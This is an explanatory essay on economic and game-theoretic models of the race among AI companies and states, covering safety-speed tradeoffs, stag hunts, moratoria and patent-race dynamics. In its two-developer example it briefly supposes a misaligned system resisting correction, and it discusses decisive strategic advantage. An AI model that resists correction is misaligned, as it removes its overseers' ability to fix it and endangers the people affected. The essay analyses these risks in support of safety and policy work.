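# The race to advanced AI: rival systems or levels of one capability scale

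## Two descriptions of the race

The EA Forum's *AI race*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines an AI race as a competition between rival teams to be first to develop advanced artificial intelligence. The teams can be private firms or national governments. In late 2026 a handful of American companies lead. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released twelve major models between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year so far, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala. Elon Musk's xAI competes with them. OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest rivals. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly triple Anthropic's, but for 2026 Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, expects Anthropic's revenue to be $53 billion, while OpenAI expects its own to be $35 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s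 giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports these figures and notes that the two companies count sales differently, but still treats the reversal as a sign of how quickly a lead can disappear.

The governments of the United States and China are in the race too. Washington restricts China's access to high-end chips, though it licenses some sales, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Superintelligence, which officials and company leaders now name as the goal, means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing AI companies, defines the race more exactly. The race starts when an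 AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every domain.

People who model this competition disagree about something basic, namely whether the entrants are building different things.

### The two pictures

In the separate-systems picture, each developer builds its own system. The systems differ in how dangerous they are or in whose purposes they serve, and the outcome depends on whose system arrives first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal version. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its system works as hoped with probability *s* and causes a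 disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The teams also care who wins. Each has a degree of "enmity", and at the maximum of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The EA Forum entry describes a "winner-take-all" race, in which the first team gets all or most of the benefits. Those benefits might be large enough to give the team a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could overpower everyone else.

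In the single-scale picture, all developers climb one scale of capability with much the same technology, and the danger depends on the highest level any of them has reached and how ready the world is at that time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities are numbers on the same line. The higher number is the *frontier*. A third number, the safety threshold, represents the state of safety research and the preparedness of institutions, and it rises at a steady rate whatever the firms do. No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits, and the danger is the same whichever firm holds the frontier.

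Suppose one firm is at level 7 and the other is at level 5, so the frontier is 7. If the second firm climbs to 6, the gap between them halves, and the first firm's lead, the time its rival would need to catch up, presumably shrinks too. The danger doesn't change, because the frontier is still 7. Each firm has a reason to want to be ahead, since in Fudenberg and Koh's setup a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but the firm in second place still earns money.

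OpenAI's chief scientist takes a single-scale view of the technology. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly draw on one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, fluent conversation appeared in OpenAI's models at a log-perplexity of about 0.99, with GPT-3.5, and useful step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, with GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Because these figures cover only OpenAI's models on its own test data, they are decent evidence that its systems line up on a scale, but no evidence that Google's or Anthropic's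 line up on the same one. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Whether developers advance together depends partly on *spillover*, meaning progress by one developer that also moves its rivals forward, through publication, imitation, hiring or theft. In Gan's analysis of the two extremes, each lab has its own frontier when findings stay private, but all labs share one frontier and none can get ahead when every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. The industry is between these extremes because releases come with a lag and labs keep some research private.

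| | Separate-systems picture | Single-scale picture |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between entrants? | The systems: how safe each one is and whose purposes it serves | The height each developer has reached; at any given level the systems are much alike |
| Whose safety work counts? | The winner's | Everyone's, along with the preparedness of institutions, at the date when the frontier reaches a dangerous level |
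| What spreads from one developer to another? | Little or nothing | Methods and findings, so that one developer's progress pulls the others up |
| What is the prize? | Control over what happens next, perhaps for good | A larger share of the profits, while rivals carry on earning |
| What is a lead worth? | It decides which system the world gets | Money, and some room to pause; it does not make the level itself any safer |

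These are pure cases, and a model can combine features of both columns. In Gan's model, labs keep their findings private and compete for a prize, as in the left-hand column, but they all use the same technology, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what every lab stood to gain. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. The danger depends on how fast the labs develop, not on which one is ahead.

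Governments also draw on both descriptions. Chip restrictions make most sense if it matters whose system is first. The alert channel for serious AI incidents that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), fits better with a danger that both countries are approaching together. Bessent presented the dialogue and the competition as compatible. OpenAI's position is closer to the single scale. Its policy statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, rejects "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner" and proposes shared capability thresholds that developers would pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI is also one of the competitors, and a common rule would spare it the disadvantage of being careful alone, which it complains about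 in the statement.

Writers on AI have long disagreed about how much a lead is worth. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page of wiki notes, tabulates what several of them expect of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks a single project could get massively ahead of the rest of the world, while the safety researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson think it could not. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo does not expect a sudden jump by one project, but thinks one could still come to dominate. Nobody has yet been in a position to check these opinions.

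A lead can also improve a lab's chances without guaranteeing that it wins. In Gan's baseline case, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one third when all three are level. Gan chose the strength of this effect so that the labs in the model would race at an assumed speed, so the figure illustrates a moderate advantage and does not estimate any real company's position.

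### An example with two developers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Developers A and B are racing to build a system that reaches some critical level of capability, and each has an even chance of being first. The disaster to avoid is a failure of *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend. A system that pursues something else and is capable enough to resist correction could do enormous damage.

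Suppose first that the systems differ. A's carries a 20 percent risk of disaster and B's carries 60 percent. The overall risk is half of 20 plus half of 60, or 40 percent. Now raise A's chance of being first to 80 percent:

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 percent.

On these numbers, helping A win lowers the risk of disaster by 12 percentage points, so someone who cared only about avoiding disaster would have good reason to want A to hurry.

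Suppose instead that both systems carry the same 40 percent risk at the critical level, because their developers use similar methods and know similar things about safety. Raising A's chance of getting there first from 50 to 80 percent then leaves the risk at 40 percent, since 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 40 = 40. But if everyone reaches the critical level a year later, and safety research in that year lowers the risk at that level to 30 percent, then the risk is 30 percent whoever gets there first.

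The benefit of shifting the odds toward A equals the size of the shift times the difference between the two systems' risks. In the first case that is 30 percent of 40 points, or the 12 points above. In the second case the risks are the same, so the benefit is zero. The argument for backing the more careful developer therefore depends on how much the systems differ in risk.

That difference can also disappear if A gets its 80 percent chance by skipping tests, which makes its own system riskier. B contributes 12 points to the overall risk (0.2 × 60). If A's own risk rises from 20 to 35 percent, A contributes another 28 (0.8 × 35), and the total is back at 40 percent. A could do better by giving B its safety methods. If that lowered the risk from B's system to 20 percent, the overall risk would be 20 percent whichever of them won.

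The two cases differ most when A slows down alone. If the systems differ, and A's caution cuts its chance of being first to 20 percent, the overall risk rises to 52 percent. If the systems are alike and B arrives on the same date as before, the risk stays at 40 percent, because a delay helps only if it postpones the first arrival.

Other cases fall between these two. If A's system carries a 35 percent risk and B's a 45 percent risk, the overall risk at even odds is again 40 percent. Raising A's chance of winning to 80 percent would lower the overall risk from 40 to 37 percent, while a delay that cut each system's risk by ten points would lower it to 30 percent at even odds. A person can therefore believe that A is the safer developer and still think that time matters more than A's position in the race.

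### Risk over time, and why slowing alone is hard

The example treats disaster as a one-time risk at the end of the race. Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan, spread the risk over time with a *hazard*, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year makes a catastrophe about 11 percent likely. The total is slightly below 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only to the cases with no catastrophe in earlier months.

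Treating the risk as a hazard reveals a drawback of delay that was missing from the example. A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months at each level, and the hazard continues during those months. Which effect is larger depends on how much people learn in the extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only lengthen the exposure in Gan's model, so the ten points of improvement in the example depend on someone doing the work to produce them.

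The example also treated each developer's speed as fixed, whereas real developers choose their speed in response to one another. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, though the players may all dislike the result. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach one by each cutting their precautions a little in response to the others' cuts, until no team gains by cutting further.

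Fudenberg and Koh give an example of this. They call developing at full speed racing, and developing only as fast as safety advances pacing. For a middle range of hazards, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria, but both firms would earn more if both paced. A firm that slowed down alone would give up its lead for a short period of safety, and its rival would press on. Firms that expect each other to race can therefore get stuck in the worse equilibrium.

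### Levels within one system

"Capability levels" can also refer to how advanced different abilities are within a single system. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the abilities of leading systems "jagged". Systems that write code and answer expert-level science questions still struggle to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space, or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. A dangerous capability could be among a system's more advanced ones.

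This is a problem for any single-number measure. Perplexity, Pachocki's candidate, measures the base model, which is the product of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one metric and describes it as "essentially pretraining loss". Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining. Pachocki answers that these techniques mostly harness intelligence the base model already has. If he is wrong, and later training adds new abilities that vary from company to company, two systems with the same score could be dangerous in quite different ways.

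## Races between separate systems to a finish line

Most formal models of AI races assume that competitors are building separate systems and that the race ends when one of them crosses a finish line. After that, the others' work matters little. The models differ on how careful competitors will be, largely because they make different assumptions about what each competitor expects to happen if it holds back.

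### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong and colleagues built the model that many later ones start from. In it, the team with the highest capability minus safety, or *c* − *s*, wins. A team with capability 0.5 that chooses safety 0.2 scores 0.3 and beats a team with capability 0.7 that chooses safety 0.5 and scores 0.2. The weaker team wins because it chose less safety, and its system then has an 80 percent chance (1 − *s*) of causing a disaster.

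Every team gets a payoff of 0 if there is a disaster. If the winning system works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, so that skimping makes up for the gap. Its expected payoff from winning is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to challenge the leader as long as

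(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking a challenge, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, the follower takes no precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity drops to 0.5 and the gap stays the same, the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. Enmity has to fall to 0.2 before the leader takes full precautions.

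The teams' capabilities affect risk only through the gap between them, so teams at 0.9 and 0.7 take the same risks as teams at 0.3 and 0.1. If the two teams are equally capable, the formula gives zero safety for any enmity above zero.

This gives some support to people who want a careful developer to stay ahead, but less than it might seem. All the teams in the model have the same preferences. The leader is more careful than it would be in a close race because of its lead, and any other team with the same lead would be just as careful. The model therefore supports wanting some team to be well ahead. An argument for wanting a particular company ahead also needs a claim about how that company differs from its rivals.

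### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. In one case each team knows only its own capability, and in another no team knows even that. They draw capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means capability matters more than skimping on precautions, since full precautions lower a team's score by at most 1 point. The table shows the results of their formulas for a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

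| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, improves its odds of winning only slightly by cutting safety, and the cut makes its system riskier in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if that capability is low, but such a team rarely wins. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens much more often than a win by a low-capability team.

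The exception is when enmity is low and skill matters little. Teams that know everything can then be safer than teams that know only about themselves. Teams that know nothing are always at least as safe as either. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that developers were close to knowing nothing, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that release dozens of models a year and publish test scores for them have a much better idea of where they stand, which makes the race more dangerous if the model is right.

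Adding teams usually raises the risk. When teams know each other's capabilities, this is because the average gap between the best two of *n* teams, μ/(*n* + 1), shrinks as teams join. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk instead, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win in a larger field.

Gan credits Armstrong and colleagues with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. But their model has no payoff for a world in which nobody builds AI, so it can't show whether the teams would be better off without the race. In several models from 2026, competitors may race to build AI even when its expected value to them is negative.

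### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety slows the firm down but lowers the chance of "doom" if it gets there.

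If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Presumably this is because a firm benefits from its safety work only if it wins, and it is less likely to win against more competitors. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Dziuda explains why in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). The other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". She and her co-authors think this may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

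The critical number also matters for policy on resources such as computing power. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on how dangerous AGI is at arrival reverses at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms use some of them for precautions. A firm can also help by credibly committing to caution, since its competitors should then slow down too. This is more hopeful than Fudenberg and Koh's example, in which one firm slows down and its rival presses on.

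Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a starker version of the same conclusion. Two players, which he takes to be the United States and China, are each able to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is aligned and worth *V*, of which the player that deployed second-best, so to speak, by not deploying at all, gets a share *S* close to zero. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The payoffs are:

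- for the player that deploys: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the player that doesn't: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them to decide whether to go first. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not affect when the players deploy.

Suppose, for illustration, that *I* is 10, π is one half, *D* is 100, *S* is zero, and AGI is currently worth 60. The player that deploys first expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and the other player expects −50. Deploying has a negative expected payoff, but it is 20 better than letting the other side deploy first. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, so that *D* is 1,000, the payoffs become −480 and −500, and deploying is still 20 better.

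With the original numbers, a player prefers to go first once AGI is worth more than 20, but going first has a positive expected value only above 120. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". A planner who cared about both players would wait until AGI was worth 220, because the planner counts the catastrophe once for each player. Raising *D* to 1,000 leaves the lower end of the suicide region at 20 and moves the upper end to 1,020, so in Tan's model a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without deterring anyone.

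Tan also considers players who believe that their own system would be safer than their rival's. The catastrophe term then no longer cancels, and it favors deploying first. If a player puts its own chance of success at 50 percent and its rival's at 45, the point at which it wants to go first drops from 20 to 10. With *D* at 1,000, the point is below zero, so the player would deploy a worthless system just to keep the rival from deploying. The more such a player fears catastrophe, the stronger its reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to have leverage over the industry's safety standards, and in Elon Musk's reasons for founding xAI.

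The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys at once with the same chance of catastrophe, which makes holding back useless by construction. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, he writes that a player that waits survives, so the threshold for striking first rises with the destruction a war would cause. His formula for this threshold is the same as the one for the upper end of the suicide region when the loser gets nothing. The two cases differ only in what happens to a player that waits, which in an AI race depends on the other player.

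### A close finish and a distant one

Tan looks only at the last moment of the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds. In each round the competing teams share a small benefit from their existing products, and the team that completes the last round gets a large prize. Teams that follow safety procedures pay a cost and move at speed 1. Teams that ignore them move faster, at speed *v*, but each risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings. The probability of disaster is *p* for a team that never follows the procedures. Unsafe teams may also get caught and earn nothing for that round.

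Teams in this model copy whichever teams are doing well rather than working out an optimal plan, and Han and colleagues calculate which behaviour prevails in the long run. Some teams always act safely, some always act unsafely, and some start safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

If the finish is close, the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe teams each get half the prize. Two unsafe teams also get half each, but *v* times as fast, and they keep it with probability 1 − *p*. The teams are therefore better off both being safe than both being unsafe when *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, when *p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

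An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe team and half of it against another unsafe team. A safe team wins half against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. Across the two pairings, safe behaviour earns half a prize, while unsafe behaviour earns one and a half prizes that arrive *v* times as fast but are lost with probability *p*. Safe behaviour spreads by copying only if its half prize is worth more, which means *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

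If unsafe teams are 50 percent faster, these boundaries are at 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, the teams race and are better off for it. Above 78 percent, the danger is great enough to make them careful. In between, they would all be better off being safe but end up unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think that forcing teams to be safe would help only there. When more than two teams compete, the dilemma zone grows and the range in which teams become careful on their own disappears.

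If the finish is far away, the small benefits from each round add up to more than the prize. Safe teams then do best over a wide range of risks, and the dilemma reverses, so that teams are sometimes more careful than is best for the group. Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases. That advice doesn't carry over well to catastrophic AI, because the model measures welfare as the teams' average earnings and excludes harm to anyone else. A more useful result is that the pressure to cut corners depends on how near the competitors believe the finish to be.

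### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A promise to stop is then worthless unless somebody enforces it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy and a few months' advantage could be permanent. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, claimed that deterrence doesn't work unless the chance of doom is far above 50 percent, because if one side builds an aligned system in secret, it has won and the other can't retaliate.

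*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both of them and disagrees. Its model has two sides that each decide whether to build superintelligence. Put winning at +1, losing at −1, doom at −*d* and the situation in which neither builds at 0, and let *p* be the chance that the winner's system causes doom. If the other side isn't building, a side that builds alone expects (1 − *p*) − *pd*. This is below zero, and so worse than leaving things as they are, whenever

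*p* > 1/(1 + *d*).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, *p* has to be above 50 percent, which is about where Ash put it. The threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part. Each side wants to hold back if the other does. If the other races, each side wants to race too, because the risk of doom is the same either way and racing gives it a chance of winning. Both outcomes are equilibria, and both sides prefer the one in which nobody builds.

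This argument is consistent with Tan's, although the two seem to conflict. The example in which AGI is worth 60 and *D* is 100 can be extended to include the outcome Tan leaves out, in which nobody deploys and both players get 0. If both try to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, each expects −40, the average of −30 and −50.

| | The rival holds back | The rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
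| **A player holds back** | 0 | −50 |
| **A player deploys** | −30 | −40 |

This is a stag hunt. A player that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same, since 0 is better than −30. A player that expects its rival to deploy should try to deploy first, since −40 is better than −50. Tan accurately describes the bad equilibrium, in which both players race, and the essay points out that there is also a good one, in which both hold back.

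With these payoffs, the whole suicide region, from 20 to 120, is a stag hunt. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when AGI is worth between 120 and 220, because a player then gains by deploying alone but the two together lose. Making the catastrophe worse extends the stag hunt to 1,020. Tan treats this as bad because players race over a wider range, but they could also sustain a mutual pause over a wider range.

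Tan answers this by contrasting his model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published at RAND, an American research organisation, in which cooperation becomes stable once the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. In his account, their players choose before the race begins, whereas his are already in it and take the rival's acceleration for granted. That reasonably describes how some governments and companies think, but it is also an assumption about their expectations, which an agreement might change. Another difficulty is that AGI may become more valuable over time. A pause that holds by itself when AGI is worth 60 would need enforcement when it is worth 150, unless safety research had improved the odds by then.

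### When would a state want a moratorium?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the choice between racing and pausing for two states of unequal strength. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the state wins, while pausing slows the state down but removes the risk from its own system. Winning safely is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, measured relative to that prize. A parameter for technological uncertainty sets how much the outcome of the race depends on luck.

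The formulas in their appendix give thresholds for *C* when two states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty (0.1 on their scale). If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the stag hunt again, which Roussel and colleagues call Trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that can't be sure of winning by cutting corners has less reason to cut them.

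A capability gap between the states can prevent a mutual pause. When *C* is 2, evenly matched states can sustain a pause, but if one state leads by 0.2 on the model's capability scale, the laggard prefers to race. The leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, since it would probably win anyway. If the laggard pauses too, its chance of winning is only 12 percent, but racing against a pausing leader raises that to 38 percent. A gap also makes the leader more careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but there the laggard gives up instead of taking advantage of the leader's caution.

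There are reasons to be careful with these results. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. More importantly, a pause in the model isn't quite a moratorium, because somebody still builds superintelligence and wins the prize, with no risk of catastrophe. If safety research can't bring the risk close to zero, pausing is worth less than the model assumes. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly recognise the danger, citing opinion polls, open letters and new government safety institutes. These show that concern has grown, but not that any government thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

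A stag hunt doesn't guarantee a good ending either. In Han and colleagues' model with a close finish and a 50 percent speed advantage, safe behaviour is the best reply to safe behaviour once the risk is above 67 percent. But unsafe behaviour still spreads at risks up to 78 percent, because a safe team loses so much when it meets an unsafe one. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout therefore still applies even if he has the wrong game in mind. Both sides might prefer a pause but not trust each other enough to begin one. The essay's author accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

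### Without a finish line

In all these models, the race ends at some moment. Without such an endpoint, several of their results lose their meaning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader chooses its level of safety, Δ/*e*, for a single contest with a single launch, so the result does not apply to companies that release a new system every few months. Tan's thresholds compare going first with going second in one irreversible deployment. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical number of firms depends on the value of reaching AGI, so reaching it must be a recognisable event.

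Without a finish line, the pressure to race doesn't necessarily vanish. It mostly fades in Han and colleagues' case of a distant finish, which is close to having none, because the teams live off what they earn along the way. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms have no finish line and can still race forever, because whoever is ahead earns higher profits at every moment. Without a finish, the final sprint disappears, and so does the argument that one has to win no matter what because there won't be another chance.

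Roussel and colleagues say the race in their model ends too early. The losing state might keep pursuing its own superintelligence, which would change both the risk and each state's incentives.

### If losing still pays

The assumption of a single winner makes the races fiercer. In Tan's model, the point at which a player wants to go first rises as the loser's share of the prize grows. At an equal split there is no such point, and players deploy only when deploying is worthwhile in itself. For players to wait as long as the planner would, the loser must receive about 45 percent of the prize in the example where *D* is 100, and 49.5 percent where *D* is 1,000. Racing at a loss therefore depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything, but giving the loser a modest share won't stop it when the catastrophe is severe.

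*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds profit sharing to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Firms pledge in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Winning then matters less to them, which has the same effect as lowering their enmity. Suppose the gap is 0.2, enmity is 1, and the firms pledge half the prize and regard these donations as half as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls to two-thirds, and the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The pledge therefore reduces the danger but still leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

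The moratorium model is more sensitive to the winner's advantage. If that advantage drops from 1 to 0.7, the minimum harm from catastrophe needed for two evenly matched states to sustain a pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. The states could then agree to wait even if they thought losing control would be slightly less bad than winning would be good.

A race with several winners can be too slow from the firms' joint point of view if coming second is attractive enough. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay entering a market so that they can learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's risk. This delay would be hard to predict from a model in which the loser gets nothing.

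The AI industry now has several winners, since companies trailing the leader also earn billions. Defenders of the single-winner assumption can reply that they are describing the end of the race, not today's market. Their case rests on the claim that the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else. These models either assume that claim or vary it, and none includes an argument for it.

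### If the loser's system can also fail

Armstrong and colleagues state that only the winner's precautions count. Suppose instead that the follower also launches its system, and that the two can fail independently. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. The chance that both systems work is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent, so the chance of disaster is 92 percent instead of 60. The teams might choose differently if they expected this, but a large gap would no longer be enough to make the outcome safe. The leader would also have to stop the follower or make the follower's system safe.

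Tan's cancellation effect also disappears if every additional system adds danger. The catastrophe drops out of a player's decision only because holding back does nothing to prevent it. A player that stays out would then reduce the risk to itself, so the size of the catastrophe would affect its decision again. Dziuda's point that a firm may as well take part becomes weaker for the same reason.

In the comments beneath the essay on the prisoner's dilemma, its author argues that if a losing side's misaligned system can still cause doom, then above some level of risk each side does best to pause no matter what the other does. Let *q* be the chance that a misaligned system which comes second causes doom anyway. With the essay's payoffs, pausing is better even against a racing rival when *p* × *q* × *d* is greater than 1. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good (*d* = 9), *p* must be above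 11 percent when *q* is 1, or above 22 percent when *q* is one half. Above these thresholds, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and neither side needs to trust the other in order to pause.

Han and colleagues' results are more robust. In their basic model, a disaster hurts only the team that caused it, but letting the damage spread to the other team does not change the boundaries of the dilemma zone for a close finish.

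The argument for pausing alone also has a weakness, because it treats the risks from the two systems as independent. If the developers use the same methods, their systems probably share the same flaws, and the second will mostly fail where the first already has. The second system then adds little danger, so a developer that stays out of the race prevents little. Choi and colleagues find that a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are more closely correlated.

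## Races along a single scale of capability

On a single scale, a developer in second place can keep improving its systems and selling them, so the gap between rivals matters as well as their order. Economists have studied that gap since the 1980s in work on patent races. Those races still end in a prize, but the firms advance in steps, watch each other's progress and can drop out before the end.

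### When a laggard gives up

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) ask when a patent race stays competitive and when it becomes a monopoly. In their simplest model, two firms do research at the same fixed pace, and a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the time it has already spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to repay one firm's research, but not the research of two competing firms. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out at once.

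If both firms keep going, the leader will be the first to gain so much experience that it would break even against a rival that never quit. From then on the leader will certainly stay, so the follower can expect only losses and has to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower saves its money by leaving at the start, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, because it has no way to become the favourite.

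A follower that can leapfrog the leader has a reason to stay in the race. In one version of the model, research has two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. A follower that gets lucky in the preliminary stage takes the lead, and the old leader may quit. In another version, a firm can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Each firm sees its rival's work only after a delay, so a follower can take two steps before the leader responds. Firms that are level and near the end both take two steps per period. A firm that is two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader slows to one step per period.

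When the follower is one step behind, both firms have to be unpredictable. Suppose the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 10, a double step costs 30, and the leader needs one more step while the follower needs two. The leader takes a single step 60 percent of the time, and the follower gives up 60 percent of the time. If the follower takes a double step and the leader a single step, they tie, and the follower's even chance at the patent is worth 50. The follower's expected winnings from a double step are 0.6 × 50 = 30, which equals its cost. As the delay shrinks toward zero, even a follower one step behind gives up.

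In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers published another influential model, which treats the race as a tug-of-war between two firms. At each turn both firms choose an effort, and a firm that tries harder is more likely to win the turn and pull the marker one step toward its own end. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (Hammond, 2022) reviews the model in detail and reports formulas for costs that rise with the square of effort. Under these formulas, the leader's effort is 1.4 times the follower's just past the midpoint, 2.8 times one step further on, and 5.7 times after another step. By then the leader's effort has fallen to a quarter of its peak, because its rival has almost stopped trying.

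A small difference in how much the players value winning can also decide a long contest. In Hammond's version of the tug-of-war, a difference of about one part in ten thousand is enough, because the player with slightly less to gain becomes discouraged and stops spending.

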